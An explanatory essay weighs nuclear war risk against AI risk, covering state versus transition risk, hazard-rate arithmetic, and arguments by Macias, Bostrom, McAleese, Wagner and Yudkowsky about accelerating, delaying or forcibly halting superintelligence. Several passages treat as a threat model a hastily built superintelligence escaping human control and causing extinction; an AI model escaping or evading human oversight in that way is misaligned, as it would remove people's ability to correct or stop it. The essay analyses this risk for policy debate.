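# Nuclear War Risk and AI Risk: Does Faster AI Development Trade One Danger for Another?

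## What is being compared: a yearly risk and a one-time risk

Nuclear weapons have threatened whole countries since the mid-twentieth century. Nine states now have them, and the United States and Russia hold most of the warheads. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer worry. Several companies openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task, and some of the field's leading scientists believe it could cause human extinction.

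People disagree about whether getting advanced AI sooner would make the world safer or more dangerous. Some argue that faster AI is the way out of nuclear danger, because each year without a capable and friendly superintelligence is another year in which a nuclear war may start. Others argue that faster AI adds more danger than it removes, because a superintelligence built in a hurry may escape human control and cause human extinction, which is irreversible. A third group argues that faster AI raises nuclear danger itself, because a sudden shift in power could push nuclear-armed states into a war they would otherwise avoid.

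*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) argues that a superintelligence that pursued the goals its makers intended would be powerful enough to eliminate every other threat to human survival. Researchers call such a system aligned, and they call the work of giving it those goals alignment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, warns that the present course of AI development has a high likelihood of leading to catastrophe, possibly including human extinction. The causes it lists include loss of control over AI systems, misuse by malicious actors, and war between great powers. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that very rapid change makes leaders more likely both to choose nuclear war for rational reasons and to blunder into it.

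These positions could both be partly right. AI could raise the chance of nuclear war for ten years and then lower it permanently, which would justify both the fear of the transition and the hope for the period after it.

### State risk and transition risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the debate's basic distinction, between state risks and step risks, in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* (2014). Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, adopted the distinction in chapter 7 of *The Precipice* (2020) but called step risks "transition risks".

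A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, and it builds up for as long as the condition lasts. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* uses asteroids as an example. Unless somebody learns to deflect them, the chance that a large one hits the Earth by 2030 is higher than the chance that one hits by 2029, because the period is longer. A transition risk comes from passing into a new condition. It starts when the transition starts, and its total size does not in general depend on how long the transition takes. So there is a standing reason to end a state risk early, but no such reason to hurry or postpone a transition. Andy Fitch, who interviewed Ord about the book for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, said that societies need to address state risks quickly and manage transition risks sustainably.

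Nuclear war is mostly a state risk. The weapons and rivalries it requires already exist, and each year brings some chance of a miscalculation or of a crisis that leaders fail to contain. McAleese therefore groups nuclear war with asteroid strikes, as a danger whose probability accumulates over time. The label doesn't fit completely, because the invention of the bomb was itself a transition, and the danger it left behind rises and falls with politics. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a review of the risks about four years after his book came out, Ord judged that nuclear risk had gone up. He pointed to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the approaching end of the last major arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and the collapse of funding for arms-control work.

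The arrival of superintelligence is mostly a transition risk. On McAleese's account, the total risk to humanity jumps during or just after the creation of the first such system and then stops rising, because either the catastrophe has happened or an aligned superintelligence is preventing all further ones. This assumes that the first system settles the outcome. If several rival systems appeared, or if each new generation brought a fresh chance of losing control, the danger would persist, much as the danger from nuclear weapons has since 1945, and AI would become partly a state risk.

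Both kinds of risk also appear in economic work on growth and survival. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) first treat state risk alone, then add policy, and finally add transition risk. They start from the claim, which they trace to Ord and to earlier writers such as Derek Parfit and Carl Sagan, that humanity is living through a "time of perils" and will eventually either secure its stability or perish. This claim is compatible with either side of the dispute about speed, because a person who believes it may want to hurry through the dangerous period or to take more care during it.

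Classifying a risk as a state risk or a transition risk does not show how large it is. The EA Forum entry argues that most of the danger lies in transitions because state risks tend to be natural, transition risks tend to be human-made, and human-made risks are a much larger group. Nuclear war does not fit this pairing because it is a human-made risk that accumulates year by year. McAleese avoids the problem by putting human-made state risks in their own category.

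According to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the state risks of waiting in a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. The notes also record a dissent by Kenzi Amodei. Astronomers can detect roughly 10^22 stars but have seen no sign of a civilisation spreading among them, so there must be at least one step between a bare star and a spacefaring civilisation that almost nothing gets past, known as the Great Filter. If this step still lies ahead of humanity, it is probably not hostile superintelligence, because an AI that destroyed its makers and went on to colonise space would be just as visible as the makers would have been. The filter is then more likely to be a danger that strikes before AI arrives, which makes waiting look worse than Bostrom thought.

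Readers in the group had two good replies. The first was that an AI could destroy a civilisation without ever leaving the planet. The second was that the known dangers, even taken together, do not look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation in the universe, which suggests that the hard step is in the past. The Great Filter may still be a reason to worry about unidentified dangers, but it provides very little evidence about nuclear war in particular.

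### From a yearly chance to a chance over decades

People usually state nuclear risk per year and AI risk as a single figure, so comparing them requires a conversion. The conversion uses the hazard rate, *h*, which is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

Take a hazard rate of 1%. The chance of getting through one year is 99%. The chance of getting through two years is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and the chance of getting through *n* years is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. Whatever is left over is the chance that the catastrophe has struck at some point. In general:

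chance over *n* years = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

| Hazard rate | Over 10 years | Over 30 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.5% a year | 4.9% | 14.0% | 39.4% |
| 1% a year | 9.6% | 26.0% | 63.4% |

Multiplying the yearly risk by the number of years gives nearly the right answer when the result is small, but too high an answer when it is large. For example, a 1% yearly risk over thirty years would come to 30%, which is too high because it includes the risk from years after the catastrophe has already happened.

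A small yearly risk can become substantial over a lifetime. At 1% a year, the chance of catastrophe passes one half after 69 years. At 0.1%, this takes about 693 years. At any constant rate above zero, the chance eventually approaches certainty. *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* (Rendall, 2022) argues that thermonuclear war is therefore inevitable in the long run if nobody does anything, yet each government and each generation may leave the problem to the next. But the rate need not stay constant, because governments can lower it by means that have nothing to do with AI.

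The yearly risk can also jump. If 29 quiet years each carry a 0.1% risk of nuclear war and a single crisis year carries 10%, the chance of war over the whole period is about 12.6%, most of it from the crisis year. So if faster AI development makes nuclear war more likely, the effect can matter a great deal even if it is brief. Anyone choosing how fast to develop AI also can't treat the nuclear risk as fixed, since the choice may change it.

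The reverse conversion, from a long period to a yearly rate, is safe for a state risk but misleading for a transition risk. McAleese cites Ord's estimate of about a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI this century. Spread evenly over a hundred years, that is roughly 0.1% a year, the same as the first row of the table. But nearly all of the risk falls in the period around the system's arrival, whenever that is, and its size depends on how well people have prepared by then. The yearly figure wrongly implies that the danger accrues whether or not anyone builds the system.

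The conversion makes it possible to estimate how much nuclear risk a delay adds. At a hazard rate of 0.5% a year, waiting ten more years for superintelligence means a 4.9% chance of nuclear catastrophe in the meantime. The delay adds all of that risk only if superintelligence would have ended the nuclear hazard on the day it arrived. If it would only have halved the rate, the world would have faced a risk of about 2.5% anyway, and the delay adds about 2.4 percentage points. The delay also lowers the risk from AI, but the formula can't be used to calculate by how much.

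### Detonation, catastrophe and extinction

A hazard rate only makes sense for a specified event, and "nuclear risk" can refer to at least three events of very different size.

The smallest event is a hostile nuclear detonation, in which a state or terrorist group uses one weapon against an enemy. The only cases so far are Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Next comes a war that kills tens of millions of people. The largest expert survey on the subject used a threshold of 10 million deaths, and "nuclear catastrophe" means an event above that threshold. The largest event is human extinction, which writers in this field usually group with equally complete and permanent outcomes under the name "existential catastrophe". Ord described one such outcome to Fitch, in which a disaster ruins the environment so badly that the survivors remain foragers forever.

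Bostrom's earlier paper, *Existential Risks*, distinguishes endurable harm from terminal harm. Victims of an endurable disaster can recover or find ways to cope, however great the destruction. A terminal disaster annihilates its victims, or cripples them so badly that they can never again live the kind of life they hoped for. By that test, even a war that kills 10 million people is endurable for humanity as a whole, though plainly not for the countries that fight it.

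For nuclear weapons each event sits inside the one before it, so the probabilities can only shrink along the way:

chance of extinction by nuclear war = chance of a nuclear catastrophe × chance that such a catastrophe ends in extinction

The second factor may be very small. Ord says he did not rate the existential risk from nuclear war higher because, with current arsenals, there is no known scientific pathway from an all-out war to human extinction, and nobody has a solid account of how such a war would permanently end civilisation. He also expects arsenals to grow, perhaps greatly, which would weaken that reason.

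Because of this second factor, a ranking of nuclear and AI risk can reverse when the event being compared changes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the hazard rate of nuclear catastrophe is 0.5% a year, which gives 14% over 30 years, and that the chance of AI killing at least 10 million people in the same period is 5%. By that measure, nuclear weapons are nearly three times as dangerous as AI. Suppose also that 1% of such nuclear catastrophes and 80% of such AI disasters would end in extinction. The chance of extinction is then 0.14% from nuclear war and 4% from AI, which makes AI almost thirty times as dangerous by that measure.

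So two people may agree on every probability and still disagree about whether nuclear war or AI is the greater danger, because they care about different things. Ord argues that people not yet born count for no less than people alive today. From that standpoint, extinction is far worse than any war with survivors, because it destroys the whole future. For a reader who cares only about people now living, the gap is smaller, but the ranking does not always reverse. With the same invented numbers and a world of 8 billion people, a 4% chance of extinction means 320 million expected deaths, while a 14% chance of a war that kills 50 million means 7 million. If the war killed 2 billion, mainly through famine, the figure would be 280 million and the two dangers would be about equal. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes the standpoint of people now living and concludes that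 even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

The comparison of the two dangers reached a wide public on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement. It called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as comparable dangers. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

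The statement put two different events side by side, nuclear war and extinction from AI. It ranked priorities and gave no probabilities. The press release's headline made a more direct claim about size than the signatories had endorsed, placing the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, used the nuclear comparison mainly as a precedent. Countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war, and he wanted the same effort for AI. The statement took no position on whether AI should come sooner or later, and Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it while their companies were competing to build more powerful systems.

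## The case for faster AI as a way out of nuclear danger

Macias (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk*, argued that advanced AI is the most promising way out of nuclear danger, and that developing it therefore probably lowers the total risk to human survival. He meant artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can, and ultimately one that surpasses people. Three years later Bostrom also favoured faster development, but nuclear war plays almost no part in his calculation.

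### Macias's argument

Macias starts from Hiroshima, which made people aware that they could destroy themselves. He regards each year since then without a nuclear war as close to a miracle. Like Rendall, he argues that if the yearly risk never falls, a technical or political accident will sooner or later start one. He also describes nuclear war as a "funnel" that turns lesser crises into existential ones. A financial, ecological or diplomatic crisis cannot end civilisation on its own, but it makes war more likely, and a war between nuclear powers can escalate.

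Ordinary social progress might lower the risk without AI, a route Macias calls "organic stabilization". Countries once grew rich by seizing land, but wealth now comes mainly from work, education and technology, so they gain less from conquest. In his view, development also makes societies less violent, and trade and personal ties between national elites give each side something to lose. He thinks 1983 was the most dangerous year of the nuclear age, because Moscow seriously considered the possibility that a NATO exercise that November was cover for an attack. From 1991 to the mid-2010s, the trends looked much better. Then Xi Jinping replaced collective leadership in China with his own rule, Russia invaded Ukraine, and North Korea built up its arsenal. Macias concludes that human institutions fail too often for a world with nuclear weapons.

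This history is a good reason not to rely on political progress, but it doesn't show that politics can't lower the risk. By Macias's account, the danger receded for long stretches after 1983, and AI had nothing to do with it. He partly concedes this, calling the organic route "not totally impracticable" and the only one in which most people can take part.

Macias's preferred way out of nuclear danger is a superhuman system that governs, or at least advises governments. He argues that the hardest alignment problem is the one between human groups, and that nuclear weapons have already made it a matter of survival. This is his reply to people who worry about aligning AI with human interests. In his view, a superhuman system could devise better political arrangements than people can and predict their effects more accurately. It would also have great legitimacy because, not being human, it would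 have no group of its own to favour. Countries that followed its guidance would gain a decisive advantage over the others. He concludes that "accelerationism is the only prudent strategy" and that humanity should "recklessly gamble for resurrection".

Economists use that last phrase for a failing bank that makes wild bets because its owners have little left to lose. The bet makes sense for the owners only if the bank would very probably fail anyway. Macias's conclusion likewise holds only if catastrophe is already very likely. A nuclear risk of 0.5% a year is serious, but it adds up to only about 5% over ten years, so a society facing it still has a lot to lose from a bad bet.

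The claim about impartiality is also doubtful. An AI system has no family or nation, but its goals depend on training chosen by a company or a government. Macias accepted something close to this in his replies to readers. If a nuclear war came first, he wrote, some militarised state would eventually build AGI for purposes that would guarantee another "Skynet", the murderous machine of the *Terminator* films. By the same reasoning, the builder's purposes would also shape an AGI built without a nuclear war first.

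Macias's proposal has a similar problem with adoption. When a reader suggested better political institutions as another way out of nuclear danger, he asked how anyone would export them to Russia, China and North Korea against entrenched and ruthless elites. Those same elites would also have to accept rule by an AI. He would presumably answer that the countries using it would become too strong to resist, but a nuclear-armed rival might act before that happened.

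Readers also objected that nuclear war would not wipe out humanity. Macias agreed that even a full nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia would leave survivors, but he expected them to live under military aristocracies and totalitarian states organised around war. In his simplified example, civilisation needs 1,000 years to recover from a major nuclear war, but such a war happens every 150 years, so civilisation never recovers. He therefore wanted the Western democracies of 2023 to build AGI before a much worse society had the chance. On this view, nuclear war would threaten human survival more than its direct deaths alone would, because it would also cause later AI disasters. But the argument depends on a guess about post-war politics, and it supports faster development only if the democracies can speed up without becoming careless.

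Macias demanded that anyone who wants to ban AGI propose another way out of nuclear danger. One reader proposed that the United States and its allies pause AI development for a few years, design rules to restrain the race between companies, and set up a large public programme of alignment research. They would then spend about a decade developing AI more deliberately. The reader agreed with Macias that an aligned superintelligence could end all existential risks, but was willing to accept an extra decade of nuclear danger to improve the odds of getting one.

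Macias himself named some smaller ways out of nuclear danger. Cheap rockets could make missile defence workable, small reactors and local manufacturing could leave fewer concentrated targets, and artificial food could keep people alive through a nuclear winter. AI might speed up all of these without becoming general or superhuman, which weakens the case for rushing to AGI in particular.

### The argument from a silent sky

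Macias also uses the absence of visible alien civilisations, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox, to argue that nuclear war is more dangerous than AI. Like Kenzi Amodei's Great Filter argument, his relies on the idea that a hostile AI could still spread through space after destroying its makers, whereas a nuclear war would leave nothing to detect. He concludes that civilisations probably tend to die out between their first nuclear detonation and their first AGI.

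One reader replied that nobody would see an expanding AI civilisation coming. If one set out from a billion light years away at 99% of the speed of light, its first ships would reach the Earth only about 10 million years after the light from its departure. For the billion years before that light arrived, observers here would see no sign of it. The reader cited the economist Robin Hanson's "grabby aliens" model, in which fast-expanding civilisations could fill much of the universe while observers on planets they have not yet reached see nothing.

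The reply depends on how fast the ships travel. At half the speed of light, they would arrive a billion years after the first light, leaving plenty of time to notice them. So the silence is some evidence against slowly expanding AI civilisations, but very little against fast ones.

Macias's argument has another problem, which doesn't depend on the speed. A friendly AI could spread through space as visibly as a hostile one, so the silence shows at most that few civilisations reach AGI. It doesn't show how many of the civilisations that reach AGI survive it, which anyone deciding whether to hurry needs to know.

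### Speed as less time in danger

Faster, Please!'s *AI acceleration*, a newsletter essay from early 2025, makes a more general case for speed. It draws on Trammell and Aschenbrenner's work on growth and existential risk, which mentions that advances in game theory may make the world less vulnerable to nuclear war. The essay argues that if safe AI takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty reduces the total time exposed to danger. Richer societies can also afford to spend more on safety.

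The ten-step example works only if the danger of each step depends on how long it lasts. If the danger comes from taking the step at all, as with a transition risk, then hurrying doesn't reduce it and leaves less time to prepare. The essay's nuclear example has the same weakness. The essay points out that early nuclear weapons were more dangerous than today's because they had fewer safety protocols and controls. But people developed those controls over years of having the weapons, so the example supports taking time at least as well as it supports speed.

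Faster, Please! also reports a dissenting result from the Stanford economist Chad Jones. He found that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about advancing AI for economic gain, since even infinite wealth might not justify a risk of extinction. His exception, on which Bostrom builds his whole case, is AI that helps people live longer, because longer lives directly offset the risk of losing them.

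### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom argues that people would still be in danger if humanity declined to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and civilisation faces continuing existential risks that he expects to grow as other technologies advance. He therefore compares building superintelligence to risky surgery. Critics often compare AI development to Russian roulette, but a person who declines to play Russian roulette is safe. The surgery patient has heart disease and, without an operation, a small chance of dying each day, which adds up over time. The operation is much more likely to kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years of life in better health.

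Bostrom considers the standpoint of people now living, which he calls "person-affecting". In the simplest version of his model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Someone with a constant yearly chance of dying, *m*, can expect to live 1/*m* more years. Bostrom puts the average remaining life expectancy at 40 years, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.5% a year. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would lower everyone's death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years.

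If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, people can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years from launching and 40 years from never launching. Launching gives them more years whenever *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%. Bostrom's general formula also allows for life getting better as well as longer:

highest acceptable risk = 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. The threshold rises to 98.6% if life becomes twice as good, and falls to 33.3% if quality stays the same and superintelligence adds only 20 years.

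In an online discussion of the paper, Bostrom said the 97% figure shows only that life expectancy goes up for any risk below that level, not that such a risk is acceptable. One reader pointed out that the formula gives the same score to a 97% risk of everyone dying as to killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that there may be moral reasons to treat the two cases differently, and that his later models include considerations the first leaves out.

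### Ageing drives the result

The risk of nuclear war barely changes the 97% threshold. Bostrom's 40 years comes from ordinary life-expectancy statistics, which include no deaths from a future nuclear war. Suppose each person also has a 0.5% chance of dying in one each year. This is a generous assumption, because even a terrible war would probably leave many people alive. The total annual death rate before superintelligence then rises from 2.5% to 3.0%, which moves the threshold by half a percentage point.

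| What superintelligence ends | Death rate before | Death rate after | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ageing (Bostrom's case) | 2.5% | 0.07% | 97.1% |
| Ageing and nuclear war | 3.0% | 0.07% | 97.6% |
| Nuclear war only | 3.0% | 2.5% | 16.7% |

The last row isolates the benefit Macias cares about. If superintelligence ended nuclear war but people still aged, life expectancy would rise from about 33 years to 40, and launching it would be worthwhile only if the risk of it killing everyone were below 16.7%. If the yearly chance of dying in a nuclear war were 0.1%, the limit would be about 3.8%. Neither limit is tiny, but both are within the range of risks that many people worried about AI already consider realistic.

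This also explains why Bostrom sounds so different from his book *Superintelligence*, which judged the risks of waiting to be low compared with the risk from AI. Most of the change comes from the fact that he now counts deaths from ageing. Ageing doesn't threaten the survival of the species, so it matters little to someone trying to prevent extinction, but it matters enormously to someone trying to keep the present population alive.

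Nuclear war matters from both standpoints. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper noted that a big nuclear war could devastate people now alive even if humanity eventually recovered. The same participant thought the person-affecting standpoint would favour a much slower pace of AI development if people could somehow become safe both individually and collectively.

### How long to wait

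A choice between now and never is artificial, since people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. Bostrom therefore asks which launch date gives living people the most expected years. Let *p*₀ be the risk of killing everyone if the launch happens today, and let safety work reduce that risk by a fixed fraction *g* each year. With *r* = −ln(1 − *g*), the best delay in years is:

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

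When the expression in the square brackets is 1 or less, the best delay is zero. The reasoning behind the formula is that another year of waiting is worthwhile as long as it saves more expected life, by making the launch safer, than it costs through deaths during that year. Bostrom's results include these:

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
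|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | no delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting to launch is often pointless if safety improves very slowly, because people die in the meantime for little reduction in risk. A long wait is also unnecessary if safety improves very quickly. The longest delays make sense when the starting risk is high and safety improves fairly slowly.

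For a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's best delay is eight months. By the same formula, adding a 0.5% yearly chance of dying in a nuclear war reduces the delay to zero. But if superintelligence would end nuclear war and not affect ageing, the best delay is about 16 years, or about 25 years with a starting risk of 50%. On Bostrom's method and these numbers, someone who wants superintelligence only as protection from nuclear war should therefore be willing to wait many years.

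Bostrom then adds considerations one at a time. For a starting risk of 50% and progress of 10% a year, discounting future years at 3% lengthens the best delay from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the best delay falls to 6.7 years. If people also value each additional year less as their lives get longer, it rises to 8.4 years. After that wait, the launch still has a 20.6% chance of killing everyone.

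Bostrom's most practical suggestion is to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth": reach AGI quickly, then pause before deploying it. This follows from dropping the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Before AGI exists, researchers can only study weaker systems. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their work, so he expects a burst of progress that soon slows down. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the starting risk is 20%. The risk falls by 5% a year until AGI arrives, then at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year. If decision-makers could choose the speed of every stage, their best course would be to reach AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. If the starting risk is 80% instead, hurrying towards AGI is no longer worthwhile.

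In this part of the paper, Bostrom treats the risk of war as a reason for shorter pauses. He warns that systems approaching AGI could raise geopolitical stakes enough to trigger a major war, and he calculates how long the best pause would be if the general death rate doubled once AGI became available. In the scenario just described, with the arrival date of AGI now fixed, the best pause shrinks from about nine months to less than four. This calculation attributes the extra danger to lingering near AGI. It leaves out the possibility that a faster approach would itself make war more likely, in which case some of the danger should count against acceleration.

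### Pauses that go wrong

Even where his calculations favour a pause, Bostrom doubts that governments would carry it out well. He lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. A pause might come too early, so that people are unwilling to pause again when it matters. Work might move to less scrupulous developers. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that ending it sets off a sudden and more dangerous jump in AI capabilities. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

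Several items on the list directly concern war. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military. A campaign for a pause could draw governments' attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify the competition between them. Countries that signed a treaty could accuse each other of cheating, which could cause a conflict. During a pause, the world would also remain exposed to dangers that more advanced AI might have reduced, including nuclear war.

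Bostrom gives no probabilities, so the list can't show that a pause would do more harm than good. Some of the same problems could also arise without a pause, since an open race gives governments reason to involve their militaries and distrust each other. He looks most favourably on a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, though he notes that current leads are only a few months. For a close race between the United States and China, he suggests a temporary halt to large training runs, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle.

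### The people outside the calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom leaves out people not yet born. The omission is striking because Bostrom's earlier work did much to persuade people that future generations matter. Those generations would lose very little from a ten-year delay compared with extinction.

A participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper tested how much this omission matters by assuming that living people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, this moves the launch from eight months away to 11 years away. Living people's life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk of killing everyone at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. In this case, even modest concern for future people removes most of the urgency.

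Haggstrom also doubts that Bostrom's model describes what living people want. Many care about their descendants and humanity's survival, and he expects that most would reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. The fact that nuclear arsenals were built without such consent is a poor reason to impose a second danger without it.

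Bostrom anticipated some of these objections. In his note introducing the online version, he explains that he had planned a second analysis, aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside because the paper was already too long. He adds that anyone looking for the best timeline overall would need to consider important factors that the paper doesn't cover. In the discussion, he writes that he would not argue that the person-affecting standpoint is correct, or that he endorses it all things considered. He sees it as one possible part of a more complex view, and the paper states that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

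Haggstrom calls the restriction to living people a "deniability clause" and fears that policymakers will act on the paper's conclusions and overlook it. The fear is reasonable, because the surgery comparison and the harbour slogan are much easier to remember than the restriction. Within that restriction, the paper still shows that most living people have a strong personal interest in AI that cures ageing. That interest is a separate argument for faster AI, and it would be nearly as strong in a world without nuclear weapons.

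## The case that faster AI adds more danger than it removes

Wagner, the commenter who proposed a long pause to Macias, shared much of his fear. He found a yearly risk of about 0.2% of full-scale nuclear war believable, which would make it one of the likeliest causes of death for a 45-year-old. But he thought the argument "cuts both ways". He put the nuclear risk over the next thirty years at perhaps 0.5% a year, or roughly 15% in total (the exact figure is 14%). He considered the AI systems of 2023 far less dangerous than that, but thought the total risk from AI by 2053 might well be as large.

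Wagner would not have accepted more AI risk in exchange for less nuclear risk even if each danger gave him a 15% chance of dying by 2053, because a hostile superintelligence would be more likely than a nuclear war to kill everyone. His rate for nuclear war implies about a 4.9% chance of one during the extra decade he was willing to spend on alignment research. He did not want an indefinite pause, because a war or a secret project would eventually end it.

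Macias's best reply was that the survivors of a nuclear war would build a worse AI. Wagner partly accepted this, agreeing that a war would leave civilisation poorer and more warlike. But even in the extreme case where every nuclear war eventually led to a fatal AI, a ten-year delay would improve humanity's chances if it cut the risk from AI from 15% to below about 10.6%. Wagner's argument therefore still holds if a decade of research can remove about a third of the danger.

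### What a year of delay adds and removes

In 2022, McAleese compared delaying AI with speeding it up, counting only existential catastrophes. His rule is that a year's delay lowers total risk if the extra alignment research removes more risk than another year of exposure to other existential risks adds.

To estimate the benefit of research, McAleese asked how likely a superintelligence would be to cause an existential catastrophe if somebody built one immediately. He thought the probability could be 90% or higher with no alignment work. Ord's estimate of 10% for the century assumed a serious effort to reduce the risk. McAleese therefore chose a figure between the two, 50%, and guessed that each year of research would lower it by about one percentage point. At that rate, the problem would take about fifty years to solve.

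For the other side of the comparison he used Ord's estimates:

| Danger other than AI | Existential risk per century | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001% |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| All other natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001% |
| Engineered pandemics and other future technologies | about 8% | about 0.09% |

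The first five rows are state risks, which together add about 0.003% a year. A year of alignment research removes about 300 times as much risk as they add. McAleese concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without building up much risk. Nuclear war would have to be about 1,000 times as dangerous as Ord estimated to cancel out the benefit of a year of that research.

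The size of this margin depends on counting only existential catastrophes. Someone who also wants to avoid a war that kills 10 million people might use an annual nuclear risk of 0.5%. A year's delay then adds half a percentage point of nuclear risk and removes one percentage point of AI risk. Delay is still the better choice, especially since the AI disaster would be much worse, but an error in either estimate could now change that conclusion.

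McAleese thought the best argument for speed came from the last row of the table. Only a few governments can build nuclear weapons, but advances in synthetic biology might one day allow almost anyone to cause an existential catastrophe. An aligned superintelligence that arrived before those technologies could help humanity develop them safely. If it came later, humanity would have to survive them without its help and then face the risk from AI as well. He called the plan to build superintelligence before these technologies the "reordering" strategy.

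The drawback of reordering is that it leaves less time for alignment research. Suppose that building superintelligence now carries McAleese's 50% risk, and that waiting would mean facing the full 8% risk from other technologies first. Waiting gives a better chance of surviving both if it brings the risk from AI below about 45.7%, which would take a little over four years at his rate of progress. If research removed only a tenth of a percentage point a year, the same reduction would take more than forty years, and reordering would look much better. Nuclear war would still matter very little to the comparison, because even a tenth of a point is 100 times the risk it adds each year.

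McAleese described his estimates as very uncertain and argued that they only needed to be right to within a factor of ten. That accuracy is enough for the comparison with state risks but not for the comparison with other technologies, where an error that large could change the result. He also expected alignment research to eventually become less productive, so he did not recommend delaying for centuries.

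Instead of reordering, McAleese favoured differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. If governments also slowed the riskiest work in biology and nanotechnology, they could delay superintelligence without facing those dangers in the meantime. This would require extensive cooperation, which a war between great powers could make impossible. He therefore thought rivalry between nuclear powers mattered more for its effect on AI than for the chance that a nuclear war would end civilisation. He also warned that hardware would keep getting cheaper during a delay, so more groups, including some without safety teams, could afford to build a superintelligence.

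### A halt backed by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to work on AI alignment, believes that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone. If he is right, the nuclear risk of waiting hardly matters, because no one can build a safe superintelligence until the methods change. In a *TIME* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) called on governments to shut down all large training runs and the computer clusters that carry them out. He also wanted governments to limit the computing power that anyone, including militaries, could use to train an AI, and to track the chips.

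Yudkowsky argued that governments should give preventing extinction from AI a higher priority than preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs. If a country outside the proposed international ban built a large computing cluster, he argued, the participating countries should be ready to destroy it with an airstrike. He and Nate Soares repeated the call for a ban in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would outlaw owning more than a handful of the most advanced chips without international monitoring, and they accept force against an unmonitored data centre as a last resort.

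The obvious objection to pre-emptive strikes is that they could start the nuclear war everyone wants to avoid. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article was alarmed that a prominent member of that community wanted governments to commit to such strikes, even against nuclear powers. The commenter saw this as the kind of drastic conclusion people reach when they trust a calculation too much.

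Yudkowsky later said that he meant conventional strikes and was not proposing the first use of nuclear weapons. His broader answer is that a superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it. A government that understood this would not want the data centre and would have little reason to go to war over losing it.

But a government that understood the danger would probably have joined the agreement already. Strikes would be needed against governments that do not believe in the danger, and those governments would see an airstrike as an ordinary act of war. The risk of enforcement therefore depends on which countries stay out. If the United States and China both joined, they could put heavy pressure on a smaller country before using force, but if either stayed out, enforcing the ban would mean bombing a major nuclear power.

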